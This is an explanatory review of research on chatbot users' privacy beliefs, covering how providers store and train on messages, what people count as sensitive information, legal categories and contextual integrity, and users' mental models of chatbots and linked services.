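# What people believe about privacy when they talk to AI chatbots, and what they think they can do to protect themselves

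## How a chatbot handles a message, and how researchers study what users believe

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer written messages in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to continue a piece of writing. The provider is the company that runs the chatbot and receives the messages (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for these three). People use chatbots for spreadsheets and recipes, and also for medical results, debts, legal trouble and bereavement. Their idea of where their messages go affects what they type, and it is often incomplete and sometimes wrong.

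Since 2023, researchers in usable privacy, which studies how people understand and manage what happens to their data, have been asking chatbot users what they believe about privacy and how they think they can protect themselves. Judging their answers requires knowing roughly what a chatbot does with a message.

### From the keyboard to the provider

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, give an invented example based on real use. A user asks ChatGPT whether it can explain diagnostic codes, the short labels that doctors in the United States use for illnesses. ChatGPT offers to do so and requests the code. The user then pastes in an entire email from the doctor, which contains three codes along with the patient's name, the doctor's name, and the clinic's address and phone number.

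Before the user presses send, the chatbot's provider normally has none of this text, although other software on the device, such as a browser extension that offers to improve prompts, may be able to copy it. The email then travels to the provider over an encrypted connection, so a stranger on the same network cannot read it. The model cannot work with encrypted text, so the provider's servers decrypt the email on arrival, which means the encryption does not hide it from the provider.

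According to Zhang and colleagues, popular chatbots run on remote servers because the models need a great deal of computing power and providers have to moderate content. Once chat logs leave the device, the user loses control over them. People who run an openly available model on their own computer avoid sending their chats to a server, but few users of the big commercial chatbots do that. If a user types a message into another company's app that uses the provider's model, both companies receive the message.

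On the server, software combines the provider's standing instructions, the earlier messages of the same conversation, perhaps some stored facts about the user, and the new message into one text for the model to process. The model computes a reply from this text, one word or part of a word at a time. Answering does not change the model's parameters, which are the numbers that hold what it learned in training, and the model itself keeps no record of the conversation. A chatbot can refer back to an earlier remark because the software supplies the earlier text again, so a follow-up question about one of the codes sends the doctor's email through the model once more. Many chatbots can also search the web or use connected services while they answer, and part of the message may then go to those services.

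The reply appears on the screen, and the provider saves both sides of the exchange, normally under the user's account. The list of past conversations beside the chat window displays this record. Providers may also keep other copies, such as backups, so a conversation can remain on the servers after it disappears from the list. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hoovered up as a data point* that companies can keep what users disclose for long periods, give developers access to it and train models on it. Whether they do depends on the provider, the type of account and the user's settings.

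These later uses reach different people. Memory, a product feature, carries facts about a user from one conversation to the next, but only within that user's account. If it stores the fact that the user has a sleep disorder, a request for a holiday plan a week later might bring suggestions for quiet hotels. In human review, the provider's staff or contractors read conversations to check safety or quality, so a stranger may see the email. Training reaches the most people, because if the provider adds the email to a later model's training text, the email has a small influence on the parameters used to answer every user. Deleting the email from the stored history afterwards does not change the trained model, and models can sometimes reproduce pieces of their training text, which researchers call memorisation. The record can also reach outsiders through a court order, a sale, a shared link or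 a break-in.

Several of these mechanisms look the same to users. Someone who says "It remembers what I told it" could be describing the resending of earlier messages, the memory feature, or memorisation in a trained model. Starting a new conversation stops the resending but doesn't affect saved memories or training.

### Why a wrong picture can still guide action

A mental model is a person's working picture of how a system operates, which they use to predict what the system will do and decide how to act. It can be useful even when it is wrong. In a well-known study of home heating, Kempton (1986) interviewed people about their thermostats and found two theories. In the feedback theory, which matches the engineering, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on or off to hold the chosen level. In the valve theory, the dial works like a car's accelerator, and turning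 it further makes the furnace produce more heat. Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held the valve theory, and suggested that it may work very well in daily life. Someone who holds it and turns the dial down at bedtime and up in the morning does what an engineer would do, though for the wrong reason. But if they return to a cold house and turn the dial far past the temperature they want, the room warms no faster and later gets too hot.

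In *Two theories of home heat control* (2012), Kempton calls such a picture a folk theory. People learn folk theories from everyday experience and from one another, whereas specialists get their theories from scientific literature or controlled experiments.

A homeowner turns the thermostat dial according to how they think the heating works, and the wiring determines only what happens next. A person's belief about a system can therefore affect their behaviour more than the system itself does. Two people who use the same chatbot under the same policy will send it different messages if only one of them thinks it is confidential. If the provider changes its policy, neither will change their habits unless they hear about it.

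Chatbot users are also less likely than householders to find out that they are wrong. A householder notices an overheated room within the hour. The user who sent the doctor's email, believing that nobody would read it, sees the same reply whether or not a reviewer later opens the email.

There is some direct evidence that people's beliefs about privacy can affect what they tell a chatbot and which chatbot they choose. *PrivacySIM* (2026), a test of how well language models can simulate people's privacy choices, summarises an earlier study of 846 adults in China on health consultations with a chatbot. Many participants disclosed personal information despite high stated concern, partly for convenience and partly because they believed, sometimes mistakenly, that the chatbot would keep it confidential. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a paper on chatbots as a source of mental health support,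 several participants chose Claude over ChatGPT because of the privacy protections that Anthropic stated at the time. But participants in that paper who knew a lot about data practices were not reliably more concerned or more careful, so correcting people's mental models may not be enough to change what they do.

Users' mental models sometimes leave out parties that receive their information. In *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), a study of voice assistants, older adults found it hard to imagine that the device passed information through the cloud to Amazon, to outside developers or to their doctor's office. Someone who doesn't know these parties are involved has no reason to wonder what they receive. The researchers also had to explain what they meant by "an Amazon employee" before participants could judge whether such a person should have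 the information.

### How researchers find out what users believe

Such misunderstandings are a constant risk in this research because nobody can observe a mental model directly. Researchers infer it from what people type, say, draw, tick or do. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes user research on this generation of chatbots as limited, mostly small interview studies and single-country surveys. Four projects with different methods give the most detailed picture of what users believe.

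Chat logs record what people did when they did not think a researcher was watching. Zhang and colleagues used a public collection of about 50,000 ChatGPT conversations, which users of a browser extension for sharing chats had saved between December 2022 and March 2023. A detection program flagged some 30,000 of them as containing personally identifiable information (PII), details that identify a person directly or in combination. The team randomly drew 100 conversations from those with the most flagged details per turn and 100 from the other flagged ones, then coded them by hand. Only 106 contained PII, as the program had often wrongly flagged a celebrity's name or a made-up telephone number. This proportion is not an estimate of how often users disclose such details, because the team deliberately picked conversations where it expected to find them. The logs also do not show what users were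 thinking, and people who install a tool for sharing their chats may be less guarded than others.

To study how users think chatbots work, the same team interviewed 19 people by video in July and August 2023, most of whom used a chatbot at least weekly. The recruitment material left out the word "privacy" to avoid attracting people who were already worried about it. Each participant brought at least three conversations, after removing anything too private, and talked the interviewer through them. Participants then sketched how they thought the system used their input to produce replies and to improve itself. Sketching makes people fill in what happens between the message and the answer, which brings out assumptions that a yes-or-no question would miss. It may also bring out theories that people make up on the spot.

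After the drawing, the interviewers explained how the system works and only then asked about storage, training and memorisation, so the answers on those topics come from people who had just heard an explanation. Zhang and colleagues also warn that participants may have misremembered or said what they thought the interviewer wanted to hear. People with the most sensitive chats may have chosen not to take part, and one eligible person withdrew for that reason. Nineteen interviews can show that a misconception exists, but not how common it is. Both halves of the project are also dated, since they describe what early users did and thought when using the 2023 version of ChatGPT.

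Surveys give a better idea of how common a belief is. Malki and colleagues surveyed 211 UK adults who used a chatbot at least monthly, and again did not mention privacy in the study's title or description. Participants ticked the protective steps they had taken and rated their willingness to share 12 kinds of information. They also read ten scenarios, ranging from a company training its models on chats to a chatbot tricking someone into revealing their banking details. For each scenario, they said whether they had heard of it, whether they thought it was possible and how much it concerned them. To test whether participants understood privacy settings, the team showed them unbranded mock-up screens and asked what each option would do.

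This sample was not random. Over 70% of the participants had completed higher education, and all but one had used ChatGPT. Even in a random sample of this size, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. The answers are also self-reports, and people who say they remove names from their messages may not do so often. Fixed answer options can suggest beliefs to people who may have had none. Some participants in the pilot did not know what model training was, so the team put a definition at the start of the final survey.

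Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, ran an experiment inside a survey of 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. They built it on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person shared the information. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which some organisation received their ChatGPT conversations. The survey software filled in seven details at random:

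- the recipient, such as a hospital or a big technology company
- the recipient's location
- the purpose
- which conversations the recipient got
- whether the user had been asked or told
- whether the conversations were anonymous
- whether they still contained PII

The scenario details can be combined in 10,080 ways. Participants rated each scenario on two 100-point scales, one for how appropriate the use was and one for how much it would concern them. Because the details varied independently, the team could estimate the effect of each one separately, which an ordinary questionnaire does not allow.

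One drawback is that the study didn't actually share anyone's chats. The ratings also measure what people think should happen to their conversations, so they don't show whether people know what does happen. The sample over-represented men, Democrats and people with degrees. The team also departed from its preregistration, the plan of hypotheses and analysis it had filed in advance. It added the questions about trading personal data for better chatbot features later, so the answers to them are exploratory.

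Asking users to think aloud captures their reasoning closest to the moment of decision. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students at a US university use a chatbot to summarise emails, search contracts and draft replies. The students shared their screens and voiced their thoughts as they worked, so the team could match each remark to the click that went with it. A second paper, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), adds questionnaires from before and after the sessions. Both papers describe the same ten people, who took part between March and June 2025, and their participant tables match row for row. Findings that appear in both papers therefore don't independently confirm each other.

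The students used a simulation of ChatGPT's interface, connected to a real OpenAI model. It imitated memory by sending the model the last seven messages, or only the latest one if the student switched memory off. ChatGPT's own memory works differently, and Hadi Nezhad and colleagues acknowledge that this may have caused confusion. The researchers also supplied all the material, including a housing contract, a car lease and insurance papers, to which they had added names, addresses and social security numbers. They encouraged the students to treat it as real or as their own. But students risked nothing by pasting in a contract supplied by the study, and they probably shared it more freely than they would have shared a real lease.

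The team did not tell the students it was interested in privacy, but they probably had some idea, because a questionnaire at least a week before the first session had asked them how to protect sensitive information (information that a person thinks should be guarded). In the first session, the chatbot gave no warnings. In the second, one to four days later, a panel pointed out sensitive details before the student sent each message. Every student used the two versions in that order, so practice or growing suspicion could explain part of any difference between them. Ten computer science students do not represent the public, but they probably know more about software than most people do, so a privacy setting that confuses them is likely to confuse others too.

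## What people count as sensitive information

Before their first session with the simulated chatbot, the ten computer science students answered a written question about what "sensitive information" means. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues told them not to search online or consult anyone, and sorted their answers into five conceptions. Nine students expressed two conceptions each and one expressed four, so the counts for the five conceptions add up to 22.

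Seven students defined information as sensitive if other people who got hold of it could harm its owner or the person it describes. One wrote that a leak "leads to severe consequences to the person including identity theft". People using this definition have to guess what a stranger could do with the information, and someone who knows little about fraud may guess wrong. People may also have different harms in mind. Milne and colleagues grouped 52 types of personal information by the physical, psychological, monetary and social risks that people saw in them, according to *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbot memory.

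Seven students defined sensitive information by access, as information that people want to keep confidential or share only with particular others. Four of them also mentioned harm. One student compared it to having rights under FERPA, the US law that limits who may see a student's educational records. Information can be sensitive in this sense even if a leak would harm nobody. For example, a couple may want to keep their baby's name to themselves until the birth.

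Five students defined sensitive information as anything that can reveal, directly or indirectly, who someone is. This is close to personally identifiable information (PII). A phone number is sensitive under this definition, but an embarrassing confession is not if nobody could trace it. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues remark that only half the students brought this up, although people widely recognise identifying information as sensitive.

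Two students said that sensitivity varies with the person and the context. On this view, people can't tell whether information is sensitive until they know whose it is and where it is going. One of the two also described sensitive information as the kind that organisations usually handle "with multiple levels of security to prevent leaks". This definition depends on how organisations already treat the information. It covers bank account numbers, but it doesn't help someone decide whether a conversation about their failing marriage is sensitive, because organisations had little reason to protect such conversations before people started having them with chatbots.

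The question was open-ended, so the answers show what came to mind first. A student who wrote only about identity theft would probably agree, if asked, that a phone number identifies its owner.

### Five hard cases

A social security number, which US authorities and banks use to identify people, is sensitive under most of these conceptions, though they differ on other kinds of information. Thieves can use the number, few people should have it, it identifies one person, and organisations guard it. The students also treated it as sensitive. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues observed that when the warning panel flagged several kinds of detail in a housing contract, one student removed the social security numbers first.

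| Is it sensitive? | Harm | Access | Identity | Context | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A home address that is already public | Yes, if someone dangerous might turn up there | No, unless the owner still hopes to limit who knows it | Yes | More so next to the dates of a holiday | No |
| A diagnosis with no name attached | Only if someone can trace it to the patient | Usually | No, unless the illness is very rare | More so in an account that an employer manages | Yes, since hospitals protect medical records |
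| A friend's secret | Yes, if it could hurt the friend | Yes | Only if a reader could recognise the friend | Depends on what the friend agreed to | No |
| An employer's document | Yes, if a competitor could use it | Yes | Only if it names people | Depends on the employer's rules | Usually |
| A password | Yes | Yes | No | Less so once the owner has changed it | Yes |

The students disagreed about addresses. One left a street address in a housing contract because it was not "a huge privacy concerning thing". Another was surprised that the panel flagged addresses and dates of birth, then decided that they must matter. A third thought contact information was fine to share because it was "readily available". But information can become more sensitive when someone gathers it in one place. In *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), a study of how AI agents can assemble profiles of people, 60 participants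 judged scenarios in which someone looked into another person. Their ratings passed the paper's thresholds for an invasion of privacy in every scenario, even though the information was publicly accessible. They rated all 16 types of personal information as at least somewhat sensitive. The participants came from academic mailing lists and networks, and most knew language models well, so other people may be less wary.

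The access and identity conceptions differ on a diagnosis with no name attached. Someone who thinks in terms of identity may feel safe once the name is gone. One of the students copied an insurance document starting just below their own name, saying "As long as we just exclude the name, it should be fine." The materials for that task also contained dates of birth. Even without a name in the message, the provider can link it to the user's account if they are logged in, and a model may be able to infer things about the writer from details that look harmless.

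People often treat work documents as sensitive only because their employer says they are. In the interviews by Zhang and colleagues, five of the 19 participants were careful with work material because of company policies or non-disclosure agreements. One of them knew ChatGPT was good at analysing data but would not give it her company's datasets.

A password is the clearest example of sensitive information that doesn't identify anyone. People who check a message for names and addresses may leave a password in a block of code. The students' panel would have missed it too, because the panel flagged only names, email addresses, phone numbers, physical addresses, social security numbers and dates of birth. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants had a related concern about her birth date, which she refused to share because she connected it with account security and resetting passwords.

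### The legal categories

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, separates two questions that the students tended to combine. The first is whether something is personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This definition is broader than the students' identity conception because it includes information that doesn't identify anyone by itself. For example, a remark about insomnia is personal data if the provider can connect it to an account holder.

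Some personal data also belongs to a special category, which organisations may process only under stricter conditions. Xu and colleagues list racial or ethnic origin, political and religious beliefs, biometric and health data, and information about a person's sex life or sexual orientation. The diagnosis is therefore special-category data if someone could work out who the patient is. The public address is ordinary personal data, and so is the password if it belongs to an identifiable person's account. A sales forecast that mentions no individuals is not personal data, even if the company wants to keep it secret.

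The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and people there more often speak of personally identifiable information (PII). The term refers to whether information identifies someone, so it gives little indication of how damaging that information might be. State laws can go further. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) notes that the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) covers information that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or household. According to Xu and colleagues, the act also singles out precise location, account credentials, private communications and financial information. A password can therefore be sensitive in California even though it counts as ordinary data in Europe.

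Lists of data types are a poor way to identify sensitive information in conversations. In the chat logs that Zhang and colleagues read, someone who seemed to be an elementary school teacher asked for a lesson plan and mentioned the grade, the topic, and the school's name and district. None of these details is a classic identifier, but together they might identify one person. Lists can also miss the most private parts of a message. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis by Mireshghallah and colleagues that found mentions of sexual preferences and drug use in real chatbot conversations, which the usual categories of personally identifiable information capture badly.

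### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting, doesn't sort information into sensitive and harmless types. It describes each flow by five parameters:

- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender, who passes it on
- the recipient, who gets it
- the type of information, such as a diagnosis or a salary
- the transmission principle, the condition under which it passes, such as in confidence, with consent or because a court demands it

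In the previous section's email about diagnostic codes, the patient is the subject of the diagnosis, the doctor is the sender, the patient is the recipient, and both understand that the doctor will keep the matter confidential. When the patient pastes the email into a chatbot, the diagnosis and its subject stay the same, but the patient becomes the sender, the chatbot's provider becomes the recipient, and the provider's terms of service replace medical confidentiality. The email also contains the doctor's name and phone number, so the doctor is a subject of this second flow of information without taking part in it.

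Under this theory, nobody can tell whether a diagnosis is sensitive without knowing the other four parameters. The theory also accounts for the public address. A neighbour who looks it up and a stranger who adds it to a file on someone's daily movements receive the same information, but under different norms. The two students who said that sensitivity depends on context came closest to this view, though neither said what the context consists of. Of the five parameters, the access conception covers mainly the recipient.

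Researchers can turn the parameters into survey questions. Liu, Hu and colleagues did this in *Prevalence Overshadows Concerns?* (2025), the Chinese survey on health consultations from the previous section. They always made the user both sender and subject, and used four recipients, four types of information and ten transmission principles, one of them left blank for comparison. This produced 144 flows, and each participant rated a small share of them from completely unacceptable to completely acceptable.

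Tran and colleagues found no detectable effect of recipient, purpose, topic or the recipient's country in their scenarios about sharing ChatGPT conversations, although they had expected the recipient and purpose to matter. The published appropriateness figures for country repeat those for two of the recipients, apparently by mistake, so the concern ratings are better evidence about country. Ratings did depend on how the conversations were shared. Appropriateness ratings were about four points out of 100 lower when the user had not been told than when the user had been asked for consent in advance. They were two points lower when personally identifiable information remained in the chats and a little over one point lower when the chats were not anonymous. Telling users without asking for consent was rated about the same as asking.

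These effects are small. Even for a US hospital receiving anonymous chats without PII, with the user's advance consent, the estimated rating was only about 41 out of 100. Tran and colleagues suggest that participants may object to sharing their chats with anyone. If so, ratings would differ little between recipients.

When people describe their own fears, they do distinguish between those who might see their information. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health worried mainly about government surveillance and prosecution. The paper contrasts them with participants in an earlier interview study on mental health, who worried mainly about employers and insurers. A scenario that mentions "personal health and wellness" and a "government agency" in general terms may not bring such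 fears to mind.

### How sensitive people find their chats

Tran and colleagues also asked their participants to class 14 kinds of personal information as highly sensitive, sensitive or not sensitive. Most participants (82%) classed conversations with chatbots as sensitive or highly sensitive, and "sensitive" was the more common of the two answers. Participants rated chats as more sensitive than emails, social media posts, and religious or political views, but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls. Social security numbers, location history and health were also near the top. Only browsing history was statistically indistinguishable from chats. Tran and colleagues say this is probably because 96% of the participants used ChatGPT to search for information.

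The 82% may be somewhat high because participants answered this question at the end of the survey, after reading all the scenarios in which someone obtained their chats. They also had to give a single answer for everything they had ever typed, from recipes to symptoms.

Malki and colleagues instead asked their UK participants to rate their willingness to share particular types of information, from 1 (not at all willing) to 5 (very willing). The team added an instruction to assume that the information was relevant to the task, because people in the pilot had found it hard to imagine why they would share some of the items.

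| Type of information | Not at all willing to share | Special category under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and interests | 5.7% | No |
| General demographics | 9.5% | No |
| Sexual orientation | 14.2% | Yes |
| Religion or political affiliation | 16.6% | Yes |
| Health and medical history | 20.9% | Yes |
| Budget and purchases | 28.4% | No |
| Personal life and relationships | 32.7% | Not as such |
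| Work content | 47.9% | No |
| Credit score | 50.7% | No |
| Identifiable contact details | 65.9% | No |
| Personal photos | 69.7% | Not as such |
| Banking details | 93.4% | No |

The three types of information that the GDPR protects most strictly are among those that participants were most willing to share. Almost nobody would share banking details, which the GDPR treats as ordinary personal data. One explanation is that European lawmakers chose the special categories with discrimination in mind, while someone typing into a chatbot may think first of theft or of a stranger finding them. That would fit the students' harm and identity conceptions. It would also explain why so many more people refused to share banking details than a monthly budget, which shows how someone lives but doesn't let a thief empty their account.

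How sensitive people consider information is also different from how willing they are to share it. Tran and colleagues' participants put health near the top of their list, yet about four in five of Malki and colleagues' participants were at least slightly willing to tell a chatbot about it. The comparison is loose because the samples come from different countries, but a person can consider an illness very private and still describe it to get advice, as they would to a doctor. The refusals may not be very firm either, since Malki and colleagues point out that most chatbots require an email address to open an account and few participants had signed up with an anonymous one.

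Gumusel and colleagues found a similar pattern among 267 chatbot users in the United States, who were most guarded about credit card, social security and phone numbers, and more open about preferences and relationships. LGBTQ+ participants were more likely than others to share some kinds of sensitive information, so people in groups with special legal protection aren't necessarily more reserved with a chatbot. However, the team recruited participants through social media and acquaintances, and took its list of data types from studies of the early commercial internet. The list includes favourite snacks and TV shows, and was not designed around the long personal accounts that people give chatbots.

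Individuals also differ widely in ways that averages don't show. Four of Zhang and colleagues' participants were comfortable giving ChatGPT their names, while others guarded them. Of two who asked for diet and exercise plans, one gave her real weight and the other made up a number. Another participant didn't mind revealing her city, which she compared to saying "I live on the earth".

A fixed list can't reveal categories its designers didn't think of. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting 179 incidents from 146 US adults who had wanted an AI to forget something they had told it. The team sorted the incidents into 15 categories. Some match the legal lists, including health, finances, beliefs and ethnic background. Others have no close legal equivalent: shame and loneliness, a low opinion of oneself, conflicts with friends or colleagues, traumatic events, and stigmatized activities.

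Some facts about a topic could be sensitive when others weren't. A user might be happy for a chatbot to remember that they work in technology, but not that they are looking for another job while still employed, which could get them into trouble with their boss. Xu and colleagues don't report how common each category was, because they recruited only people who had regretted a disclosure or wanted it forgotten. The participants had also chosen to share all of this information, and it was often sensitive to them because the chatbot might keep it.

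### Information about other people

Zhang and colleagues often found other people's details in chatbot logs when users wanted help with something that involved friends, colleagues or clients. One user pasted in an email exchange about poor living conditions that included the name, email address and phone number of the staff member handling the complaint. The researchers call this interdependent privacy because one person's privacy depends on what another decides to share.

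In interviews, four participants were more careful with other people's information than with their own. Two of them objected to sharing it without the owner's consent, explaining, "That's not my decision to make." Three others were less concerned. One thought it was fair that people might share her information in return. Another had given a chatbot research data that included participants' full names and personal experiences, which she justified by saying her purpose was not commercial. Yet she did not like the idea of someone sharing her own data, because she worried about how the AI would judge her.

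The students in the simulated sessions were just as divided about what was sensitive. While drafting an email, one student held back their own birth date and phone number but admitted to being less careful with other people's details, "which is not good". Hadi Nezhad and colleagues report that another student shared their own details in the same task because they were "just my details, so I don't care". A third, given a set of customer complaints, considered what the company would want to keep private. One student felt unable to judge what a financial adviser would consider sensitive because the student wasn't one.

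Three of the students' conceptions are hard to apply to someone else's information, because a user may not know what could harm a friend, whom the friend has already told, or what the friend would consider private in this context. The friend will probably never learn about the message, so they can't object to it. The GDPR largely exempts what individuals do in their private lives, so it places duties on the provider that receives a friend's secret but seldom on the user who types it in.

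### Evidence from other countries

Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), an analysis of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, describes existing research on chatbot use as almost entirely from high-income countries. Newer research from other countries suggests that people there differ in what they count as sensitive.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined what ChatGPT users in several countries of the global south revealed about their health. In Brazil, 5.5% of users' conversations contained high-risk health data, the largest share of any country in the study. Users in Pakistan almost never shared such data, and 86.3% of their chats posed no privacy risk. The paper connects low disclosure with a custom of keeping health matters within the family, which leads people to ask a chatbot abstract or educational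 questions. That would be an example of the access conception, with family members as the people allowed to know. But the researchers, not the users, assigned the risk levels, and it is impossible to tell from chat logs whether someone held back or had nothing to ask.

Research in China suggests, though not conclusively, that people there are more open to sharing personal data. Liu and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which Chinese participants were more willing than Americans to share data for targeted advertising, and more accepting of coronavirus apps than Americans or Germans. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), a study of Chinese users' views on chatbot memory, proposes that Westerners would be more cautious but does not test this. Chinese users also differ among themselves. *PrivacySIM* reused Liu and colleagues' data but kept only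 the participants who had answered about mental health or medical information, because those answers varied more.

Attitudes also differ among Western countries. In *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), people in seven countries rated the trustworthiness and privacy of chatbots for mental wellbeing. Participants in Britain and the United States gave the most favourable ratings, and the Dutch usually gave the least favourable. Findings from British and American users may therefore understate how wary people are in continental Europe.

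Nobody has yet shown whether the students' five conceptions recur in these wider groups. The large surveys in Britain, the United States and China gave participants preset types of information or scenarios and did not ask what "sensitive" meant to them. Parts of the conceptions do appear in these studies. The women who feared prosecution were thinking of harm. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants withheld her phone number and address so that human reviewers could not track her, which combines harm with identity. Some of Xu and colleagues' participants wanted to control access because friends or others might open their account and read what the chatbot remembered. The employed job-seeker illustrates context. The idea that information is sensitive because organisations protect it does not clearly appear in any of these studies.

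## How people picture what happens to their words

Users decide what to type partly by guessing where it will go. Zhang and colleagues asked 19 interviewees to draw how their chatbot turns a message into an answer and how it uses messages to improve. The team sorted the drawings and explanations into three pictures of how chatbots answer and two of how they improve. Each set covers 18 of the 19 participants. The drawings date from the summer of 2023, and chatbots have since changed in ways that make some of the pictures more accurate.

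### Magic, search and prediction

Four participants, two of them with technical backgrounds, saw answering as a transaction with almost no steps between their message and the reply. One called it "some kinds of magic I don't know". Another, who said she had never thought about it before, drew arrows from herself to some circles labelled "blockchain", then to an oval labelled "LLM 4", and then to a computer showing the output. She put the circles and the oval in a separate, remote area, so she knew that her words left her computer. But the transaction view gives people little help in deciding what to type, because it includes nowhere a copy could be kept and nobody who could read one.

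Eight participants pictured the chatbot as what the paper calls a "super searcher", which looks for keywords on the internet, or in a database drawn from the internet, and combines what it finds into an answer. One expected fixed rules to match keywords to databases, another thought people helped to produce the answers, and a third believed the chatbot's knowledge base included users' conversations. These details matter for privacy. If the chatbot searches only the web, a message is like a search query and never becomes part of what others search, but if it also searches conversations, any user might come across another's.

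Seven of the eight were using GPT-3.5, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, which answered from its parameters and couldn't search the web. The eighth used Bing Chat, which could. By 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can all search the web. The model writes a query, software sends it to a search service and adds text from the results to the model's input, and the model then writes a reply. One participant had described the system as picking out keywords, searching, and then trying to "combine the answer", which is a fair account of a chatbot with web search. That description also suggests a real risk, since a query about a rare illness in a small town could send both details to the search service. But it leaves out the provider, which receives the message whether or not the chatbot searches.

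Some chatbots can now also draw on a user's earlier chats, so the participant who imagined that answers came from a store of conversations would be partly right today. However, these chatbots use only the chats in that user's own account.

The remaining six thought of ChatGPT as a "stochastic parrot", a nickname for a model that strings words together by probability. They understood that a single trained model produced each word from the user's input and the words before it. This was the most accurate picture in 2023, and it correctly includes no search through other people's chats. All six had technical backgrounds, but so did three participants who didn't share this picture. It is less complete now, because chatbots have separate components for gathering information, which the six did not expect. It also covers only how the reply is produced, so someone who understands it fully may still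 not know how long the provider keeps the conversation.

### Ratings and training text

Eight participants thought ChatGPT used their messages to judge how satisfied they were and learned to give more answers like the ones people rated highly. Some thought it also used messages as labels, to find a well-rated answer when someone else asked a similar question. One supposed that human reviewers marked answers as good or bad and decided which ones to reuse.

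People who think this way expect that their words won't appear in other users' answers. One participant couldn't see how the zip code in her message could affect a future response. This idea resembles a real method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate a model's replies and training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, a model trained this way may also memorise the user's original message, including the zip code.

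Ten participants thought of their messages as training text. One said the system might "use the data as an output for somebody else". Five of the ten had technical backgrounds. The others didn't know how training worked but still expected their information to turn up in replies to other users. Information can leak this way, but thinking of messages as training text can make the leak seem more immediate than it is, because providers train models only periodically and may not use a given chat at all.

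Two of these ten believed that the training affected only their own personal model. One had noticed that the answers got much better during a conversation and concluded that the model was adapting to her. The better explanation is that the software kept resending the earlier messages. The other didn't want to share her ChatGPT account because someone else's messages might spoil her model's training.

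Memory features have since made "it is tuned to me" partly true. A chatbot with memory can give two people different answers to the same question because it adds stored facts about each of them to the input, though the model's parameters are normally the same for both. The participant who guarded her account would now have good reason to, since a friend using it could add to the chatbot's memory of her or ask what it has stored about her. A provider can also use the same conversation to train the shared model, so what someone types could still reach other users, even though a person who pictures a private model might assume it can't.

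Participants who understood how a chatbot answers did not always understand how it improves. Five of the six with the "stochastic parrot" picture thought of their messages as training text, while the sixth saw them only as a sign of quality. The eight "super searcher" participants split evenly between these two views.

### The company behind the chatbot

People may also be wrong about which companies receive a message, especially when a chatbot works with another service. For *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people in the United States, aged 18 to 62, who had all used chatbots before. Each participant tried to book a New York hotel room with both Gemini and ChatGPT. Gemini searched through Google Hotels, a service from the same company. ChatGPT used a plugin, an add-on that connects a chatbot to another service, from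 the travel company Expedia.

The researchers gave participants prompts, a shared account and a sheet of fake personal details, and varied which chatbot they used first. They stopped participants just before the booking request went out. Because the chatbots did not respond reliably, the researchers showed participants a screenshot of a successful Gemini booking to make the outcome clear. Participants then drew where their information had gone, talked through the drawing, and answered questions about anything in it that worried them.

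Wang and colleagues found four pictures, which differ in the role they give the chatbot.

| Role of the chatbot | Who handles the information | Gemini | ChatGPT | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key player | Chatbot, then its parent company | 4 | 0 | Trust in the company does not extend to the chatbot |
| Medium | Chatbot, parent company, then booking service | 4 | 0 | Trust in the company extends to the chatbot, though the two are separate |
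| Representation | Chatbot and company as one, then any booking service | 4 | 0 | Trust in the company is trust in the chatbot |
| Agent | Chatbot, then booking service | 9 | 21 | The company does not appear |

One participant who saw Gemini as a key player thought that Google had strict rules for personal information and probably kept his details in a database apart from Gemini, "which might be more secure". A woman who saw Gemini as a medium worried about giving a chatbot her credit card number, but her trust in Google reassured her. Two participants treated Gemini and Google as the same thing. One would not give Gemini payment details because of Google's past privacy problems, while the other wasn't very concerned because she already knew the company.

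The representation picture is right that whatever a user tells Gemini goes to Google, because Google runs Gemini. Someone who imagines a careful company separate from a less careful chatbot is still giving the company the information. The agent picture correctly includes the booking service but leaves out the provider. With ChatGPT, all 21 participants left out OpenAI, although anything that reached Expedia through the chatbot went through OpenAI first. Wang and colleagues consider all four pictures incomplete or inaccurate.

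The same participants were much less worried about ChatGPT. In the paper's participant-by-participant results, 20 of 21 people had privacy concerns about Gemini and five had them about ChatGPT. (A sentence elsewhere in the paper gives the Gemini figure as 14 of 15.) The difference surprised the researchers, because earlier work had found that people usually worry more when a second company is involved. They suggest that the Expedia logo gave participants something familiar to reason from. The Google Hotels logo was also on the screen, but most people either did not notice it or took it for part of Google.

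The agent picture can't fully explain the difference. Nine people had that picture of both chatbots, and eight of them were worried about Gemini while only three were worried about ChatGPT. Their opinions of Google may have mattered more than where they thought their data went. Several participants expected Google to store their details and use them for advertising.

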